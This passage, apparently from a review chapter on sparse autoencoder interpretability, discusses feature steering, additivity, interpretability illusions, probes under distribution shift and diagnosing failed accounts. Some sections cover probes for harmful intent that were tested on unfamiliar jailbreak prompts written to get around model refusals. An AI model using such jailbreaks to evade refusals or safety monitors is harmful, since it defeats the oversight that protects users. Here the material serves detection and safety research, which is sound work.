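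The best predictor of collateral change also differed between models. It was how crowded a feature's direction was in GPT-2, and the feature's direct effect on the output in Llama. When Duan switched to a Llama dictionary four times as wide, the forecasts still beat simple baselines based on how often and how strongly features are active, but choosing features by forecast worked less reliably. Anyone using this method should therefore refit and retest it for each new dictionary. Like the gradient, the method doesn't use the features' labels, and it doesn't predict which other features will change.

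### Do the effects of several features add up?

Under the invented account, ablating the singular-subject and plural-noun features together should change the lead of "is" by −3 + 2.5 = −0.5, leaving "is" with no lead. This assumes that the effects add, which they would not if two features carried the same information and the model needed only one of them. Ablating either one alone would then change nothing, and a researcher who added the two effects would wrongly predict that ablating both would also change nothing.

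Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how closely the effects of removing features add up in three models and six behaviours, including subject–verb agreement. For each prompt they took the 16 most active features and ran 384 of the 65,536 combinations of keeping or removing them. They fitted an additive model to 256 of these and tested it on the other 128. Their main measure is the share of output variation that the best additive model leaves unexplained, so 0 means the effects add perfectly.

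For agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained share was 0.022. In a control, replacing the 16 contributions with random mixtures that spanned the same space and had the same total raised the share to 0.120. The learned features did better than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. This is evidence that SAE features are more convenient units for predicting joint effects than arbitrary directions in the same space.

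Adding a term for every pair of features improved the predictions in all 18 settings, raising the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from an already high 0.978 to 0.996. The features' effects were far less additive when the researchers steered with 16 published feature directions in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the overall response on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The additive model reached a rank correlation of 0.587 on held-out combinations and left 64 percent of the variation unexplained. Adding pair terms raised the correlation to 0.779 and reduced the unexplained share to 39 percent.

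Removing active features takes away part of an existing activation, while adding 16 directions can produce an activation the model has never had before. That may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different tasks and measures. In both experiments, Ma and colleagues fitted the individual effects to combinations they had already run, then predicted held-out combinations on the same prompts. The results therefore don't show that ablating features one at a time on some prompts would predict their joint effect on others.

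### Labels at different strengths

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering at a single strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the strength in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered this feature while asking the model about its identity and collected 96 answers at each strength.

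| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Judging by the label, strengthening the feature should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer, but they became rarer whether it was strengthened or weakened. At +500 the model began to write in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, so much of the change was the text breaking down. The usual automatic check for broken text flagged none of the answers at +500.

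A feature in Gemma-2-2B with a similar label gave a cleaner result. Suppressing it at a strength of −200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2 to 61.1 percent and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6 to 100 percent. The text stayed fluent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer, but every answer had that voice, so 61.1 percent had both. At this strength, the label fits the fall in disclaimers but does not account for the change in voice.

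Such switches may be uncommon. The researchers registered a rule that counted a switch only if a feature's usual effect fell at least 30 percentage points below its peak while the text stayed coherent. They applied it to the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no further coherent switch, and even the disclaimer feature did not meet it. They attribute the null result to the model's text breaking down before its style changes, which leaves open how often labels fail at strengths where the text stays coherent.

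They also tested three Qwen features together. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes and repair instructions intact, but when all three were suppressed, 7 of 72 answers had placeholder codes where the content should have been. Five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the combined edit, never produced this pattern in 360 answers. Random directions that distorted the activations to a similar degree produced it in 6 of 2,400.

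Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are individually replaceable but jointly necessary for meaningful content. "Necessary" is too strong for an effect seen in a tenth of the answers. Some of the other feature sets also did more damage of other kinds. The experiment does show that single-feature tests can miss a joint effect, and that the form of that effect depends on which features are involved.

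### What counts as equal strength

Edit strengths are hard to compare between studies. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found an average activation length of 772 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B's chat version, so their edit of −200 was about a quarter of that. Duan added each feature's direction once at layer 12 of Gemma's base version. If the directions have a length of about 1 and the activations are of similar size there, this was a tiny edit, and the results may not hold at the strengths people use to change a model's behaviour. In GPT-2, the only model where Duan varied the strength, doubling the edit weakened the advantage in collateral change.

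Even within one study, equal strength can mean several things. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared patches between sentences that call for "is" and sentences that call for "are". They kept the model, dictionary and group of features the same, but calculated the features' activations either with the SAE's encoder or by solving for activations that reconstructed the original at least as well using the same active features. The two methods gave slightly different patches, which they then scaled to equal strength.

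On 304 new inputs for Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder's patch switched the model's preference to the other verb in 175 cases. When the researchers gave the alternative patch the same total length, it switched the preference in 164 of those cases and in one other. When they instead scaled it to change the model's output probabilities by the same overall amount as the encoder's patch, the two patches agreed in every case. The average difference between the patches' effects on the verbs was 0.181 with equal lengths and 0.021 with equal output changes.

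This makes controls such as "random directions of matched size" less clear-cut than they sound, because two patches of the same length can affect the output differently. No single definition of size was best everywhere. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement.

Matching the output change cannot be used to forecast behaviour, because it requires the model's output on the test input. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat it as a diagnostic. They also chose a single strength from other inputs, as a forecaster would have to, using patches built to differ more from the encoder's. In Gemma-2-9B the average difference fell from 0.876 to 0.704, but the difference grew on 216 of the 346 inputs.

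### Why a correct forecast can mislead

A forecast can be right about an intervention even if the account behind it is wrong about the model. In the toy model from the first section, which Lamsiyah and colleagues use to illustrate this, input A is (2, 0, 1), input B is (0, 0, 0) and the output is h₂ + h₃. Suppose an account claims that the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the answer. Patching along v from A into B gives

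h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v = (0, 0, 0) + √2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0)

B's output becomes 1, as predicted, but by a route that the model never used on A. A gradient forecast is also correct, because the dot product of the gradient (0, 1, 1) and the edit (1, 1, 0) is 1. Patching one number at a time reveals the different route.

| What is copied from A into B | B's new activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
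| First number | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third number | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The part along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

The two inputs differ in the first number, which has no effect on the output, but not in the second, which can affect it. Patching along the numbers' shared direction uses the difference in the first to change the second, which activates a previously inactive pathway to the output.

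More test inputs of the same kind wouldn't expose the mistake. Suppose every natural input has an activation of the form (2s, 0, s), and therefore an output of s. Patching along v from any such input into another produces the first input's output. The account would pass every such test and still be wrong about where the answer comes from. It would fail only on inputs where the first number isn't twice the third, such as input C in the first section, or when researchers patch the parts separately.

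Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can happen in real language models. They searched a feed-forward layer for the direction that, when patched, best changed the answer on the task of naming the unrepeated person. They found one that seemed to encode the name's position, although earlier work had concluded that this layer contributed very little to the task. They found similar directions for factual recall. Feed-forward layers are prone to the problem because later computation ignores many directions in their internal activations, so a search can exploit many activation differences that don't affect the output.

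They also found a direction that does carry the position, in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. They confirmed this with experiments on the components that write and read the position. They consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the illusion, and most of the SAEs in this section describe activations there.

Editing a direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. This is less likely with an SAE feature than with a direction chosen because it changes the answer, since SAE training doesn't select for that effect. The risk returns when researchers try thousands of features and keep the ones whose edits produce the result they want. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use a feature, because ablating it may have little effect if other components compensate.

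## Feature-based classifiers under distribution shift

If "harmful request" is the right label for a feature, the feature should be active on harmful requests of every kind, however people word them. Researchers check such claims by turning features into classifiers. They collect text that people have sorted into two classes, train a probe on a few SAE features, and test it on a different kind of text. They usually compare it with a dense probe trained on the same examples.

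A dense probe can use anything in the activation that separates the two classes, including spurious correlations in the training data. If an SAE has split the activation into the concepts the model uses, a probe limited to a few SAE features should be less able to use those correlations, and so stay more accurate when the data changes.

Suppose, for example, that all the harmful prompts in a training set are commands, while many of the harmless ones are questions. Let "harm" and "question" be 1 when present and 0 otherwise. A dense probe might learn the score

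2 × harm − 3 × question

and flag anything above 1. Harmful commands score 2, harmless commands 0 and harmless questions −3, so the probe makes no mistakes in training. But a harmful question scores −1, and the probe misses it. A probe that read only a "harm" feature would catch it, while one that read only a "question" feature would not. The argument therefore depends on picking the right feature.

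The usual way to pick features ignores their labels. For each feature i, researchers compute

sᵢ = |average of zᵢ in one class − average of zᵢ in the other|

They keep the k features with the largest s and train a simple classifier on those.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the best-known test of this idea. The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect harmful intent from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They then tested the probes on 1,014 similar prompts and 3,850 from other datasets. The shifted set contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as requests for synonyms of words in an alarming text.

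| Probe | Similar prompts | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of about 0.999 |
| Best single feature | much worse, even on the training prompts | below the dense probe, though sometimes close after further SAE training |
| About 20 features | nearly perfect | distinctly worse than the dense probe |

The larger sparse probes kept up on similar prompts but fell behind on shifted ones, whereas the researchers had expected sparse probes to lose on similar prompts and perhaps win on shifted ones. They suspected that the SAEs had seen too little chat, so they trained the SAEs further on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap.

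Limiting the number of features doesn't explain the whole gap. Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the SAE's full reconstruction, which uses every active feature. These probes scored 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations on similar prompts and 0.048 lower on shifted ones, a drop about 27 times as large. The SAE had lost information that made little difference on similar prompts but mattered more on shifted ones, so a good score on familiar data would have been a poor measure of what the SAE had captured.

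The features did help the researchers clean their data. One of the features that best separated the classes seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers removed such differences before the main comparison. They point out that this also kept the dense probe from learning the same shortcuts, so the comparison may understate what SAEs contributed.

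They could not explain why the sparse probes transferred badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely or missed some of them. Features for incidental patterns in the data may also be as easy to select as features for intent.

After this work, the team decided to put less effort into basic research on SAEs but kept them as one tool among others. They called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the change. Other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at steering models and at removing knowledge from them, and the features had known defects. The team still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, especially for exploring unexplained behaviour.

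### 113 datasets and stronger baselines

A single concept might happen to suit dense probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared sparse and dense probes on 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and sparse probes with 16 or 128 features.

They asked what a practitioner would gain by having SAE probes available. For each task, they picked the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Choosing the method on validation data stops anyone from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data. With plenty of clean data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average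 test score.

The researchers then tried four conditions in which they thought features might help more.

| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 percent of examples in one class | no average gain |
| Wrong labels | up to half of the training labels flipped | no average gain |
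| Distribution shift | new languages, altered names or harder examples | worse overall than a dense probe |

The shift condition is the smallest of the four, with eight datasets and 300 test examples each. Validation data from the old distribution can't show which method will work on the new one, so here the researchers compared a dense probe with one preselected kind of SAE probe.

A feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one, so its label should have specified English.

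They also tried using feature labels to improve transfer. For three tasks with poor results under shift, one language model labelled the eight selected features and another ranked them by relevance, taking the shift into account. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third seemed to need all eight features. The labels therefore carried some useful information about which features would transfer. But the gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so irrelevant features were probably not the main problem.

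The choice of baseline strongly affected how well SAE probes appeared to perform. Probes that read features only at the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. Probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt beat them on 19.6 percent. That share fell to 8.7 percent when the dense baseline could also use the whole prompt, by learning which tokens to attend to. More than half of the apparent wins had come from comparing a probe that read the whole prompt with one that read a single token.

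The single features did have one success. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature that seemed to respond to bad grammar disagreed with many of the labels, and those labels often turned out to be wrong. Three language models corrected the labels by majority vote. The feature was more accurate than a dense probe on the mislabelled sentences, but the two were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. It had less capacity to learn the mistakes in the training labels and apparently to learn the task as well.

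### Whether a question can be answered

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked closely at how one abstract concept transfers between very different settings, which neither of the studies above did. The concept was answerability, meaning whether a prompt contains enough information to answer its question. They searched a chat version of Gemma 2 for single features for answerability, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them. They then tested the best features on four other datasets.

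On SQuAD itself, the best features in layer 31 reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and dense probes about 0.9. On the other datasets, neither method was reliably better:

- On equations that may lack a needed value, several features and the dense probe did well.
- On IDK, which resembles SQuAD, a few features matched the dense probe.
- On yes-or-no questions, the features did badly.
- On questions about the age of a person who may or may not be famous, the dense probe did badly, while a few features did considerably better.

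Dense probes transferred almost perfectly on harmful intent, but these results are evidence against a general claim that they transfer well. Transfer was generally worse from layer 20, and training on the yes-or-no questions could make it much worse. Adding more features improved accuracy on data like the training data, but on other data it did no better than the best single feature.

Heindrich and colleagues also found that layer 20 contained good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities. The search on SQuAD had not selected them. They conclude that SAEs have potential, but that the standard search can fail even when a suitable feature exists.

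That is a fair criticism of the search, but weak support for the features. The good features came from searching 131,000 candidates on the new datasets, so their success there is not a prediction. To test prediction, one would have to freeze the newly found celebrity feature and try it on another kind of question that depends on recognising a name. A feature that works only for celebrities would be better described as recognising famous people than as representing answerability.

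### Where feature classifiers did better

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic got an early positive result in 2024 with classifiers for prompts about biological weapons. According to Heindrich and colleagues, the SAE classifiers were competitive with dense probes and in some settings transferred well to other languages. They were also brittle, and a mismatch between the text formats used to train the SAE and the classifier could be enough to hurt their performance. The task depended largely on vocabulary, which may make it easier than judging intent.

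Kantamneni and colleagues suggest two reasons why they didn't find the slight overall advantage that Anthropic reported. Anthropic used one dataset, which may have been among the few that favour SAEs. It also gave the dense baseline the highest value of each activation dimension across the prompt. Taking the maximum makes sense for features but works poorly for raw activations, whose individual dimensions usually have no clear meaning.

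Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the clearest success under a real shift. Goodfire, an interpretability company, helped the Japanese technology company Rakuten detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. For privacy reasons, the classifiers had to learn from synthetic messages but work on real ones, which differed in format, length and the mix of personal details. SAE probes lost much less of their recall than dense probes and also outperformed probes that learn where to attend. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

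A small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes when a detection had to cover exactly the right words, and beat them when covering half of those words was enough. Goodfire was reporting on its own product, but the SAE probes' advantage over dense probes is hard to dismiss, because the company tried several kinds of classifier on the raw activations and used the best.

Goodfire offers several possible reasons for the difference from earlier studies. The shift may have been larger, the SAE had fewer features relative to the size of the activation, and the probes classified each token instead of a whole prompt. Many messages were also in Japanese, and on synthetic data the SAE probes had no advantage when all the text was English. The final SAE classifier was a random forest that wasn't restricted to a handful of features, so the result is better evidence that SAE features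 are useful classifier inputs than that a few features capture a concept.

Tests from 2026 add evidence of transfer without settling the comparison. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses a very simple rule for detecting toxic text in two Qwen3 models. For each feature, it computes

Δ = share of toxic texts where the feature is active − share of clean texts where it is active

The rule takes up to ten features with the largest Δ in one layer and flags a text as toxic if any of them is active on any token. In English, the best layers reached an F1 score above 0.90. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the rule flags. Half of the test texts were toxic, so flagging every text would score 0.67.

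The same English features worked well in Russian and French without any new selection, but worse in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Transfer was better in the larger, 8-billion-parameter model. The scores come from whichever layer did best on each language's test set, so they are somewhat optimistic. There is no comparison with a dense probe trained on the same English texts, which might transfer equally well, so the result doesn't show that the features transfer better than raw activations.

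*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tests how well probes assign scientific papers from later years to one of eight fields. Probes using an SAE that works on chunks of text reached 82.9 percent accuracy, the best of the SAE designs compared. This is evidence about how to build an SAE for documents, but not about whether features transfer better than the activations they come from.

### Marks's objection

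In a public exchange about the DeepMind results, Neel Nanda, a co-author, wrote that people had hoped SAEs would discover unexpected concepts, represent concepts crisply, and decompose activations completely. The team had tested the last two, and he thought a crisp and complete decomposition should have done better.

Sam Marks, who led the work on SHIFT, disagreed that the experiment had tested either of them. He would not necessarily expect sparse probes to transfer much better than dense ones, even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly and completely into understandable concepts. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which might have been true but isn't a claim about SAEs.

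Even with a perfect decomposition, a sparse probe could do worse than a dense probe under distribution shift, as an invented case shows. Suppose a model has 40 real, correctly labelled features, one for each of 40 kinds of harmful request. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and all 40 directions share a component of 0.6 along a common direction u. The training data cover 20 of these kinds and the shifted data cover the other 20. A sparse probe on the 20 relevant features is perfect in training but useless on the shifted data, because none of its features is active on the new kinds. A dense probe that reads the activation along u gets 0.6 from every kind, and can catch them all if harmless text scores lower.

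Nanda replied that he could have accepted a result slightly below the dense probe's. He took a clear gap as a sign that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAE was poor.

Nanda also argued on practical grounds that if researchers justify SAEs by their usefulness, the SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. A dense probe takes little compute and does this better, which he counted against SAEs whatever the reason. He added that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications and known defects, and that his team disagreed about how much weight this experiment deserved.

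The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Smith and colleagues write that, in hindsight, they are unsure whether even an optimal SAE should beat dense probes under shift. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Marks agreed that anyone who had hoped for an exhaustive and highly accurate description of a model should now be more pessimistic.

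### A test with known concepts

Researchers can check part of Marks's objection on artificial data, where they know the true concepts. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated activations by adding up concept directions, with more concepts than dimensions. The shifted data consisted of combinations of concepts that were left out of the training data. The probe classified whether the strength of one concept was above 0.5.

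A small invented example shows why a dense probe can fail under distribution shift. Let three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), with strengths between 0 and 1. In training, the first and third concepts each occur only with the second, never with each other. A dense probe that tests whether the first coordinate is above 0.5 then always classifies the first concept correctly as strong or weak, because the second concept doesn't affect that coordinate and the third lowers it only when the first is absent. Now let the first and third occur together, each at strength 0.9. The first coordinate is 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the probe wrongly classifies the first concept as weak.

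When Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the true directions to infer which concepts were present, accuracy on new combinations was about 0.97. With up to 500 concepts, directions learned by dictionary learning, an older method, gave 0.92, and a dense probe gave 0.83. SAE features had no consistent advantage over the raw activations. The researchers attribute this more to the directions the SAEs had learned than to the encoder.

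This supports Nanda's expectation when the answer depends on a single true concept, which is the case where a good decomposition helped. In the example with 40 kinds of harm, the answer depends on many concepts. The disagreement is therefore about whether a category such as harmful intent corresponds to a few of the model's own concepts, which nobody has established. The artificial data can't show whether it does, and the researchers' tests on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B used familiar kinds of text. The researchers know of no public benchmark that withholds combinations of concepts in natural language.

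Marks proposed a different test, in which a person reads the features and decides which ones a classifier may use. SHIFT works this way, and he considers it a fair test of whether understanding the features helps. He also noted that deleting gendered words from the biographies works well too, which weakens his own example because it means the task was easier than it had seemed.

### Which accounts these results count against

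The results count most directly against accounts that equate a feature with a human concept wherever that concept occurs. The claim "This feature detects living rooms" was wrong for French text. The claim "These 20 features capture harmful intent" was nearly right for familiar prompts but clearly less accurate for unfamiliar ones. An account limited to a narrower range, such as English sentences containing the phrase "living room", would have been consistent with the results.

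These tests provide much less evidence about accounts of how a model produces a particular output, because people supplied the right answers and the probes did not have to predict anything the model did. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, arguing that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts that people have already specified, but are powerful tools for discovering ones they haven't. The question-mark feature was a discovery of this kind.

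A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues suggested that it would count more against SAEs if they failed to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt, than if they failed to detect harmful prompts. The difference matters most for jailbreaks, because the DeepMind team counted a prompt as harmful even if the jailbreak worked and the model no longer refused.

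Suppose a feature is active on 60 of 100 harmful prompts that contain jailbreaks. The model refuses 58 of those 60 and complies with 39 of the other 40. The feature then correctly predicts whether the model refuses on 97 of the 100 prompts, but detects harmful intent in only 60. An account on which this feature drives refusal would pass a test of predicting behaviour, even though the feature would fail the classification test. Researchers could run both tests on the same prompts by recording the model's answer next to the human label and training a separate dense probe to predict each.

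## Finding out why a prediction failed

In its second invented test, the agreement account missed 38 of the model's 80 errors. Such a result shows that something is wrong but not where. The table lists six possible faults, with a check for each. The checks should be run in order, because a later one is hard to interpret while an earlier fault may still be present. Before starting, researchers should confirm that they ran the registered model with the start-of-text token.

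| Possible fault | Check on the failed inputs |
|---|---|
| The feature is silent on text that fits its label. | Read its activation, and see whether a dense probe still finds the concept. |
| The label is wrong or too broad. | Write texts that should and shouldn't activate the feature, and measure its activation. |
| The encoder gives the wrong activations. | Keep the dictionary, but solve for the activations separately on each input. |
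| The effect runs through the reconstruction error. | Delete the error, and compare with deleting a random vector of the same length. |
| Another dictionary would have given another account. | Rebuild the account from a second dictionary by the same procedure. |
| Another part of the model compensates or takes over. | Hold later components at their original values and repeat the intervention. |

### The feature is silent on text that fits its label

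The passages that researchers use to label a feature give little information about similar passages that don't activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 activating passages for each feature and had a language model write ten similar texts without seeing a label. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

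Tian and colleagues studied an SAE with a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test, 82 (6 percent) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. The new texts might have been poor imitations, so people rated 62 that had failed to activate their feature, mixed in with other texts. The raters judged 79 percent of the 62 indistinguishable from the original passages, compared with 83 percent of passages that did activate the feature. Tian and colleagues had already dropped about four-fifths of the features they sampled, because these were too rare or stopped activating when passages were shortened, so the 6 percent describes the features that were easiest to test.

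A feature may fail to activate because of absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that activates on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word activates instead. The "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's is, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's naming of the first letter. Once the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

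This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "short" contains each at strength 1. Two separate features reconstruct it at a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along the diagonal, with an activation of √2, reconstructs it equally well at a penalty of about 1.41λ. This lower penalty is possible because "short" always starts with S. In a simulation with four concepts, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

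To count cases of absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words where no first-letter feature was active but a dense probe still identified the letter. They counted a word if a single other feature, partly aligned with the probe, had a clearly larger ablation effect than the rest. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it, but since none were free of it, changing the SAE's size is unlikely to solve the problem.

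In the agreement example, the researchers examined the feature activations on the 38 missed errors. In 20 of them, feature 118 ("the subject is singular") is inactive although the subject is singular. One of these is "The bus near the old farms". With d = 4, the account predicts that "is" will beat "are" by 3 to 2.5. Without the subject's contribution of 3, "are" wins by 2.5. Setting feature 118 to its usual activation restores "is" in all 20.

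The feature for the subject's number was inactive on 53 percent of the missed errors, but on only 29 of the 292 fragments (10 percent) where the account correctly predicted no error, so its inactivity may help explain the misses. In 24 of those 29 fragments, both nouns had the same number, so the noun feature pushed towards the right verb anyway.

A dense probe also fails to detect the subject's number in the 20 fragments, which suggests that the model itself has lost it. With absorption, the number would still be in the activation, represented by another feature, and the model could still produce the right verb, as it could still spell "short". The account's predictions about outputs might then hold even though its predictions about ablating feature 118 failed.

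### The label is wrong or too broad

When a feature doesn't activate on text that matches its label, the label may also be too broad. If the researchers can describe which cases the feature misses, they should narrow the label to exclude them. If the misses look arbitrary, the feature is unreliable and relabelling it won't help.

Language models can now search for inputs that test an explanation. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes four explanations for a feature from the ten passages that activate it most strongly. For each explanation, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and the software measures the activation. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another text. One feature from a Qwen3-4B transcoder had the label "negative contractions using n't", but it did not activate on "won't" or "don't",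 and the new label restricts it to "can't". An SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B for locks in program code activated on Python, C++ and Java examples but not on "He turned the lock on the door."

The researchers compared these labels with labels that GPT-5 wrote in one step, for ten features from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy measures how well a label can be used to write new text that activates the feature, and predictive accuracy measures how well the label predicts the feature's activity on held-out text.

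| Model and layer | Generative accuracy, one step → SAGE | Predictive accuracy, one step → SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b, layer 3 | 0.26 → 0.59 | 0.62 → 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20b, layer 23 | 0.12 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 3 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.68 → 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 23 | 0.28 → 0.56 | 0.64 → 0.67 |

SAGE keeps explanations that have already produced activating text, which partly accounts for its large gains in generative accuracy. Predictive accuracy is the fairer comparison. It improved less, and in one layer of Qwen3-4B it did not improve.

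Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, test each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't, then revise it up to four times. In one case, revision changed a label about "knowledge and understanding" of technology to one about informal French. A revised label ranked first for 64 to 83 percent of features, depending on which language model wrote the labels. This is weaker evidence for revision than it seems, because with four revised labels and one original, a revised label would rank first 80 percent of the time even if all five were equally good.

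For feature 118, the researchers notice that the subject ends in s in all 20 cases where the feature is inactive. They write pairs of new fragments, such as "The atlas" and "The map", and find that the feature is active only on the second of each pair. The label should therefore read "the subject is singular and doesn't end in s".

### The encoder gives the wrong activations

An SAE can also give the wrong activations when its dictionary contains the right directions. The encoder computes all activations in one pass, using weights that suit the combinations of features in its training data. The three-feature example from the first section shows what can go wrong. Suppose features 1 and 3 occur together at strengths 5 and 6, so that

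h = 5 × (1, 0) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8.6, 4.8)

The encoder's inner products are 8.6, 4.8 and 9.0. All exceed the threshold of 4, so it reports three active features, and the reconstruction is (14, 12). The alternative is to keep the dictionary and search for the activations on this one input, minimising

½‖h − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃)‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃|)

For a small λ, the solution is close to the true strengths of 5, 0 and 6. These strengths reconstruct h exactly with a penalty of 11λ, whereas using features 1 and 2 would give a penalty of 13.4λ. If a missing feature reappears when researchers solve for the activations this way, the encoder caused the omission.

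Barin-Pacela and colleagues made this swap on their artificial data. They matched features to concepts, then scored each method by the average correlation between recovered and true strengths. SAEs scored roughly 0.15 to 0.4, and most scores stayed in that range when the same dictionaries were used but the strengths were solved for separately on each input. Dictionaries from an older learning method scored about 0.75 to 0.95, though this fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts. With 5,000 concepts, the SAEs' directions had an average cosine similarity to the true ones of only about 0.2 to 0.35, which is too low for any encoder to make up for.

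Barin-Pacela and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how much the encoder is to blame. In the conference proceedings abstract, they say that replacing the encoder with input-by-input solving substantially improves performance under distribution shift, even with an SAE's dictionary. In the updated full text, they name the dictionary as the limiting factor. One appendix reports consistent gains from replacing the encoder, and with a tuned λ the score rose from 0.25 to 0.4 in some cases, but a large gap remained. The full text is the better guide because it has the detailed measurements, and it offers little support for blaming the encoder alone when feature-based classifiers do badly under shift.

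A researcher who solves for the activations could vary λ until the missing feature appeared. To prevent this, the agreement researchers choose λ on fragments that the account predicted correctly. With that λ, feature 118 stays at zero on the 20 silent fragments, so the encoder is not the reason it was missing.

### The effect runs through the reconstruction error

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measured how much a model's predictions change when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. They use the change to derive an upper limit on the original model's average loss:

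R(M) ≤ R(S) + ε + Δη

R(M) is the model's loss, and R(S) is the loss with the reconstruction in place, using only features that were active in a calibration sample. ε is the average change in loss caused by the full reconstruction, η is the share of new inputs that need features outside the sample, and Δ is the largest possible change in loss. The limit also includes a margin for sampling error. The researchers call the limit a certificate if it is lower than the loss from giving every token equal probability, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B.

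| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Average change in loss, ε | Most likely token unchanged | Certificate with enough data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 bits | 0.8% | no |
| 16 | 5.45 bits | 18.1% | no |
| 20 | 3.45 bits | 36.2% | yes |
| 24 | 2.61 bits | 46.6% | yes |
| 30 | 0.92 bits | 67.0% | yes |

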